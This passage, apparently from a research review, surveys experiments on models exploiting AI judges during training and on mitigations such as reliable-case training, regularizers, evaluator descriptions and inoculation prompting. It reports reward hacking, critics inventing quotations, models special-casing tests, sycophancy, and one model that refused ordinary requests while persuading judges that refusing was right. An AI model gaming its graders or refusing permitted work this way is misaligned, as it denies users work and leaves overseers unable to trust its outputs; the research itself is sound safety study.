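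These results describe what good strategies can achieve, but training may not find those strategies. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a critic attacked each solution and earned a higher reward the less the judge believed it. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But in early versions without a word limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every exchange, because the judge favored length. Even when the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, it learned during training to attack and nitpick. A limit of up to 150 words kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

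Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless the developer restrains them. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. In both cases, some of the exploitation moved from the system that proposes answers to the one meant to help the overseer.

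They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the model exploited the weakened judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both a critic and a reply, the weakened judge led to almost the same accuracy as the standard judge with a critic alone. The critic often invented quotations from the solution when the solver could not reply, and when the solver could reply, it used capital letters and accusations.

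### The same model against weaker and stronger judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared judges of different sizes more directly. Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer, and Wang used a separate set of problems with known answers for checking. An answer counted as approved if the judge's score passed a threshold, set so that 80% of correct answers passed before training. These are the results with three judges from the same family.

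| Model | Judge | False approval rate before training | Late in training | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
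| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |

The largest judge prevented the loss of accuracy but not the exploitation, since its false approval rate more than doubled with both models. Neither model learned to solve more problems. When Wang trained the larger model on the correct answers instead, the model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points on a larger set of problems. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the correct answers, so the judge may not be why its accuracy stayed flat.

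These results suggest that a stronger judge shrinks what a model can gain, but parameter count is an unreliable measure of a judge's strength. Late in training, false approvals had risen by 37% of the maximum possible increase with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 67% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, and 85% with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

It is less clear whether the surviving errors were subtler. In samples of 40 false approvals for each Qwen judge, 10 were arithmetic slips for the smallest judge, 12 for the middle one and 9 for the largest. In one solution that the largest judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Wang also showed the false answers to a Llama judge not used in the training. It was rarely fooled by answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, but it was fooled by some of those that had fooled the larger two.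 Part of the effect for the largest judge came from correct answers that the scoring program had misread as wrong. Still, the surviving errors may have been harder for other AI judges to notice while remaining easy for a person with a calculator to catch.

The models in this experiment were weak at mathematics, so many of their wrong answers were probably honest mistakes. The drop from 61% to 43% under the smallest judge shows that training can replace right answers with wrong ones that the judge prefers, but not that the model knew which answers were wrong.

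Wang also asked whether the judge's own ability matters more than the gap between judge and model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models the success of oversight as a function of that gap. It measures ability in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players, with separate ratings for each task. On the usual Elo scale, a player 400 points behind wins about one game in 11, and the odds stay the same if both players gain the same number of points. If oversight worked like this, a stronger overseer would help only to the extent that it improved faster than the model.

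Wang's results don't fit a simple version of this account. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion-parameter model, yet the first pair reached the lower of two exploitation thresholds 2.6 times sooner. With only 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, and the exception solved problems about as well as its model, so the experiment provides little evidence about overseers that are clearly less able than the model.

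### When a better score hides new errors

A judge can be more accurate on ordinary answers and still be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared an existing judge trained to check mathematics with the general model it was trained from. The math judge was more accurate (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted a lone bracket as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the general model. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the math judge in all three runs and the general model in only one. Training had removed many of the judge's ordinary errors but added a few that were very easy to trigger.

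They also tested the effect of repairing a single error. In two runs, they blocked the trick that the model had exploited first. The model began exploiting a different one, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. In two more runs, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most readily, but this did not change which trick the model exploited first. Repairing one error may therefore delay exploitation very little if a similar error remains.

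The clearest example of exploitation moving comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They studied tasks such as writing and advice, which have no answer key, so they used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores on a large set of replies. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring and others scored directly. The researchers then trained language models on the small judges' scores and had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the results.

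With the judges that did not reason, the models' training scores rose to the maximum, but the large judge's scores for them eventually fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With the judges that reasoned, both sets of scores rose, so a developer who looked only at these scores would have concluded that stronger oversight had solved the problem.

But the outputs showed that one model had stopped doing the tasks. It refused ordinary requests and included text that convinced judges that refusing was right. The researchers found this strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected. They changed the large judge's instructions several times to target the strategy, but failed to stop it. It also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a public test where judges compare pairs of replies. In the creative writing part, the model, which had only 8 billion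 parameters, beat the much stronger model it was compared with about 90% of the time.

The reasoning judges had learned from the large judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without examples of that reasoning, the models exploited those judges in the ordinary way and the large judge's scores fell. Perhaps the examples gave the small judges some of the large judge's blind spots along with its skill, so a model trained to fool a small judge also learned to fool the large one. That would be a case of the shared mistakes that Goel and colleagues warn about, although Liu and colleagues did not measure similarity in the same way.

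A person reading these replies would see at once that they are useless. The errors had become harder for AI judges to notice but not for people, so how hard an error is to notice depends on who checks and what evidence they use. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a related point about training signals in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. They consider training signals more open to correlated errors and exploitation the less those signals depend on independent evidence.

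Neither accuracy on fixed outputs nor a short trial would have predicted the result. On ordinary replies, the largest non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the smaller of the two reasoning judges did. The scores gpt-oss-120b gave to models trained with the reasoning judges also climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before rising sharply, so a 500-step trial would probably have missed the change.

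### A test that can tell the outcomes apart

A developer who wants to know what a stronger overseer does to a particular training process could run the following test.

1. Choose tasks with held-out truth, including a group that the starting model reliably gets right. False answers in that group are unlikely to be honest failures.
2. Train copies of the same model on the ordinary overseer's judgments, on the stronger overseer's judgments, and on the correct answers. The last group shows how much the model could have improved.
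3. Before and after training, have each copy predict which answers its overseer will approve. Count the errors it predicts and the ones it wrongly expects.
4. Have both overseers judge the outputs of every copy. Then give the false answers that they approved to reviewers who use other evidence, such as specialists with time to check sources.
5. Sort the false answers by pattern, block the most common pattern in the stronger overseer, and continue training.
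6. Repeat the test with a more capable model and a longer run.

Each comparison needs several runs. Wang trained the smaller model against the largest Qwen judge four times. One run passed the higher threshold for exploitation at step 119, and the other three never did.

The results would point to different outcomes as follows.

| Measurement | Advantage shrinks | Advantage moves | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
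| Predicted errors minus false alarms | Falls toward zero and stays there | Stays about the same | Falls, but stays above zero |
| False answers on tasks the model could do | Become rare | Stay common, in new patterns | Become less common, in new patterns |
| Share of approved false answers that independent reviewers miss | Stays the same or falls | Rises | Rises |
| After blocking the most common pattern | No other pattern grows | Another pattern soon replaces it | Another pattern replaces it slowly |
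| With a more capable model or a longer run | Advantage stays near zero | Advantage persists | Advantage partly returns |

In the mixed case, the developer should multiply the number of approved false answers by the share that reviewers miss. That product rose from 6 to 9 in the invented example, even though the overseer improved by every other measure.

A smaller advantage also takes more questions to detect. With the original overseer, the model departs from the truth on 75 questions in 1,000, for an advantage of 45 marks. About 150 questions are enough to put that advantage two standard errors above zero. With the stronger overseer and the better model, the model departs from the truth on only 16 questions in 1,000, for an advantage of 8 marks, and the same test needs about 1,000 questions. A developer who used 150 questions for both would probably conclude that the stronger overseer had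 removed the advantage, even if it had not.

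## Limiting what the remaining errors teach

Every stronger overseer tested so far has left some exploitable errors, so developers also need ways to train on imperfect judgments without teaching the model to predict the overseer. The main proposals are leaving out unreliable judgments, adding pressure toward honest answers, telling the model how its evaluator errs, and explicitly asking for the behavior that the errors reward.

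### Training only on cases the overseer judges well

The developer trains only on tasks where the overseer is trustworthy, such as short sums or programs with thorough tests, and hopes the model will behave the same way on harder tasks. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*.

Suppose the developer keeps 500 of the 1,000 questions in the earlier example, and only 2 of the 60 predictable errors are among them. An AI model can then gain at most 2 marks in 500, or 0.4 percentage points, by modeling the overseer, and two false alarms would cancel that gain. Choosing the questions is the hard part. If the developer keeps those on which raters agree, errors caused by a misconception that all the raters share will remain.

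*Unsupervised elicitation* uses no outside judgments. It searches for true-or-false labels that are consistent with one another according to the model. One method compares a network's internal activity when a claim is followed by "yes" and when it is followed by "no", and finds a direction along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores. The overseer supplies no labels, so the overseer's mistakes can't affect the result. But a person's opinions can be as consistent as the truth, so the method may find what somebody believes instead of what is true.

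In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on Llama models under conditions mostly missing from earlier tests. In one test, each math problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, picked at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while adding punctuation to a random solution usually lowered it by less than 5. In another test, the prompt asked whether statements from a fact-checking site were true, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

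Selecting reliable cases can also leave a lopsided training set, because the failures that matter most may be rare among them. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe. They then tested how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A simple classifier scored highest, at 0.87, but it had learned from labeled comparisons of numbers and was not trained on the lopsided set. With a smaller Llama model, it scored only 0.67. No other method exceeded 0.75 with either model.

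The methods also assigned about as much confidence to contested political claims as to arithmetic, so a developer could not use that confidence to decide which answers to trust. Combining several methods helped in some cases, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test finetuning on easy tasks, which might generalize better than the prompts and classifiers they used. Their warning that failures may go unnoticed applies to finetuning too, because developers most need these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

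### Breaking the tie

Even training only on cases the overseer judges correctly doesn't favor honesty. The honest policy and the policy that models the overseer earn the same reward on those cases, like the two reporters in the vault example, so which one the model learns depends on pretraining and other influences.

One of those influences is the reasoning that leads to a correct answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong. They told it to pass the tests even if that required special-casing the wrong one, and it special-cased that test 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and trained the model on them without that instruction. After training, the model special-cased tests more often than before on new problems of the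 same kind.

The kept solutions were honest, but in a third of them the model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to pass the tests. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training reinforced this reasoning along with the answers. The experiment used only 146 examples and an artificial change of instructions, and they doubt that this effect explains cheating by today's leading models. They also did not train on the answers alone, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning was the cause. Still, a developer who filters out wrong answers should check the reasoning behind the right ones to see what the model was trying to do.

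A *regularizer* is an extra term in the training objective that rewards or penalizes something other than matching the labels. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the diamond example, ran a contest for ways to get an honest reporter, and many of the 197 entries were regularizers. The Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main families. Some entries penalized a reporter for using too much of the predictor's internal activity. Others rewarded answers that helped a second AI, or answers that changed only slightly when the world changed only slightly.

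One proposal uses the cases of undetectable tampering, where only the direct translator's answers depend on what happened to the diamond, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same.

The Center's counterexample is a human simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, picks one at random, and answers as if that one were real. Its answers vary as much as the regularizer requires, but they still don't reveal what happened to the diamond.

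The Center had a counterexample for each main family of proposals. These counterexamples are hypothetical, and they usually assume that simulating a person is much easier than translating the predictor's knowledge. They can't show how often a regularizer would fail in a real network. The closest experimental evidence is from Burns and colleagues, who rewarded student models for trusting their own predictions. The reward hardly helped once the prompt stated the teacher's opinion.

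### Telling the model how its evaluator errs

A developer can also keep the flawed judgments and describe where they came from. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris and colleagues attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they prompt the model with a description of a stricter evaluator than any it saw in training, hoping it will behave as that evaluator would want.

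Their arithmetic experiment used a small Qwen model. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model says whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*:

| | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "correct" | max(1, *s*) | *s* |
| Model says "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

During training, *s* varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. In the final test, the prompt gave a suggestibility of 0%. For comparison, Harris and colleagues trained some models without labels and others with labels shuffled among the examples.

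| Nine runs each | Wrongful agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

About half of the users' answers were wrong, and the agreement rates appear to be shares of all questions, so the models without labels accepted nearly every wrong answer. The average for correct labels combines two different results. Three of the nine runs agreed with users no less often than the original model did. If those three stayed near 47.9%, the other six averaged about 8%.

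The reward rule helps explain why training without labels changed so little. The average value of *s* was 1, so a model that couldn't see *s* earned the same reward on average for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting it. It therefore had no incentive to stop its habit of agreeing. With correct labels, rejecting wrong answers earned more reward whenever the label was below 67%. Training thus rewarded honesty on half of the range, and the model only had to extend that pattern to the 0% label.

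The political experiment was a harder test of generalization because every evaluator in training was biased. Harris and colleagues trained a small Llama model on replies written from four perspectives, two progressive and two conservative. For example, a progressive profile came with strong replies to progressive requests and weak replies to conservative ones. They then prompted the model for an unbiased perspective, which had never appeared in training. An AI judge rated 64.8% of paired requests from opposite sides as handled evenly, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels.

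The original model, given the same request for an unbiased perspective, scored 82.0%. Correct labels therefore recovered only 15.0 of the 32.2 points lost by training on the biased data. The labels are useful only if the data also teaches something the developer needs; otherwise, the developer would do better to skip the training. The judge and the model that wrote the training replies were both Claude models, which may have affected the scores.

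A serious objection to the method is that it trains a model to attend to its evaluator. Under the arithmetic rewards, a model that is always truthful earns 1 when the user is wrong. A model that rejects the wrong answer for strict evaluators and accepts it for suggestible ones earns 1 with the strict half and an average of 1.25 with the suggestible half, or 1.125 overall. The labels therefore favor a policy that models the overseer. The models learned this policy, agreeing with wrong answers more often as the stated suggestibility rose.

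One worry is that the descriptions of how evaluators give feedback will be inaccurate. Harris and colleagues reply that describing how one gives feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback. Another worry is that a model may not treat a hypothetical evaluator as real. Harris and colleagues expect models to do so to some extent, but they are unsure. The Alignment Research Center had raised a similar problem when it considered numbering evaluators by how careful they were. The simplest way to fit such data may be to model the process that produced the judgments, and that model could behave badly when given a number the process could never have produced.

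Their results don't answer the main objection, because a safe model and a model that follows its evaluator would both behave honestly under a strict label. The two would behave differently if they had reason to think the label was false. A developer could test this by adapting the experiment with contrasting beliefs, teaching one copy of the trained model that the label always describes the real evaluator and another that developers write "0%" whoever is judging. If the second copy agreed with wrong answers more often, its honesty would depend on trusting the label.

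Describing a strict evaluator may best suit a model that already follows its grader, like the late o3 checkpoint, because it uses a tendency the model already has. The same training could create the dependence that the developer wants to avoid in a model that mostly follows the task.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer writes the training prompt to ask for what the flawed overseer rewards. If a test suite accepts programs that work only on the visible tests, the developer asks for such a program during training and removes the request afterward.

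Suppose that, for the 60 questions in the earlier calculation where the model can predict an error, the prompt asks for whatever answer the overseer will accept. A model that follows instructions now gives that answer and gets the mark, so it again scores as well as a model that ignores them, although this time the developer has kept the flawed judgments. Once the prompt stops asking for this, the model that follows instructions should answer truthfully.

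Two groups introduced the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on programs that all cheated by writing the expected answer to a visible test into the code. When the training prompts asked for this cheating, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than when it was trained without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, it also solved more problems than before training, probably because it had still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies, and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. Adding the request to data without the unwanted behavior did not significantly harm performance on those tasks, so a developer does not need to know exactly which examples are bad.

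Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the method can be selective. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

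The prompt has to bring out the behavior before training, and small changes in its wording matter. Wichers and colleagues reduced flattery by telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct, but "respond as if" was much less effective. Preliminary results also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. The developer must also know the unwanted behavior in advance, so the method can't address errors that only the model has discovered.

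Both groups used supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the request can also lead the model to try more exploits. In the most encouraging reinforcement learning result, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that inoculation in a production training setup reduced *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behavior develops others, by 75% to 90%. That figure doesn't measure how often the model exploits its grader. Anthropic has begun using the method for Claude.

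Evidence on the exploits themselves is mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated on nearly every problem while the training prompt pointed to a loophole, and almost never once that prompt was removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still exploited the reward in 23% to 45% of cases on average, depending on the test condition.

### When inoculated behavior comes back

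If a model rarely shows a behavior without the training prompt, it may only have tied the behavior to that prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this with GPT-4.1 and a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to a prompt in the training format. They then trained ten models with an inoculation instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1% of replies without the instruction.

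When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial with the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares most of the words. The results varied widely between runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers. Still, they suggest that a programming model inoculated with a request to cheat on tests might cheat again when a user asks it not to.

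Training that more closely resembles reinforcement learning reduced the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions and then asked it about other subjects. Under the exact training prompt, it gave misaligned replies 21.6% of the time if another model had written the wrong answers, but 11.6% if it had written them itself. When it had written them itself, prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer triggered any misaligned replies. Including written reasoning also lowered the rate under the exact prompt, from 18.4% to 3.1% for a DeepSeek model. These differences may partly explain Anthropic's better results, but the study did not test reinforcement learning itself.

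Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a fixed prompt can tie *wanted* traits to the training context too, even if the prompt is arbitrary. Varying the prompt's wording reduced this effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring the behavior back more strongly when they produce internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicts which prompts will trigger the behavior better than similarity of text does, so a developer could use it to choose which prompts to test first.

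The method can also replace one bad answer with another. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment in which users gave false answers to problems about greatest common divisors. With the inoculation prompt placed after the user's message, agreement with the false answers fell by an average of 20.9 percentage points. But in every condition, fewer than 0.6% of the models' replies rejected the false answer and gave the right one. The models instead refused, avoided committing to an answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's answer, so a developer who measured only agreement would have counted the result as a success.

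*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prompt with a removable set of extra weights. The developer trains these weights to produce the unwanted trait, freezes them, attaches them while the model learns the task, and then discards them. This can work for traits that a prompt can't bring out, such as hate speech that a model refuses to write. The simplest version left fewer and weaker triggers than prompting did, but it also preserved less of the wanted behavior. The developer still has to know the unwanted trait and have examples of it.

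### Which errors each method can reach

| Method | What it assumes | Errors it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training on reliable cases | The developer can identify those cases, and honesty on them carries over to others | Any error outside the chosen cases, including unknown ones |
| Regularizers | Some measurable property separates honest answers from predictions of the overseer | Any error, including unknown ones |
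| Describing the evaluator | The descriptions are accurate, and the model believes in an evaluator it has never met | Errors the developer can describe, and perhaps others that a better evaluator would notice |
| Inoculation | The developer can bring out the unwanted behavior in training, and ordinary prompts won't trigger it later | Behaviors the developer already knows about |

Inoculation has the best evidence for handling a known fault that is impractical to repair, such as a weak test suite, provided that the developer also tests the model on prompts that resemble the training prompt. For errors that nobody has noticed, a developer has to rely on a regularizer or on honesty carrying over from cases with reliable oversight, and neither has yet worked dependably when the prompt included someone's opinion.
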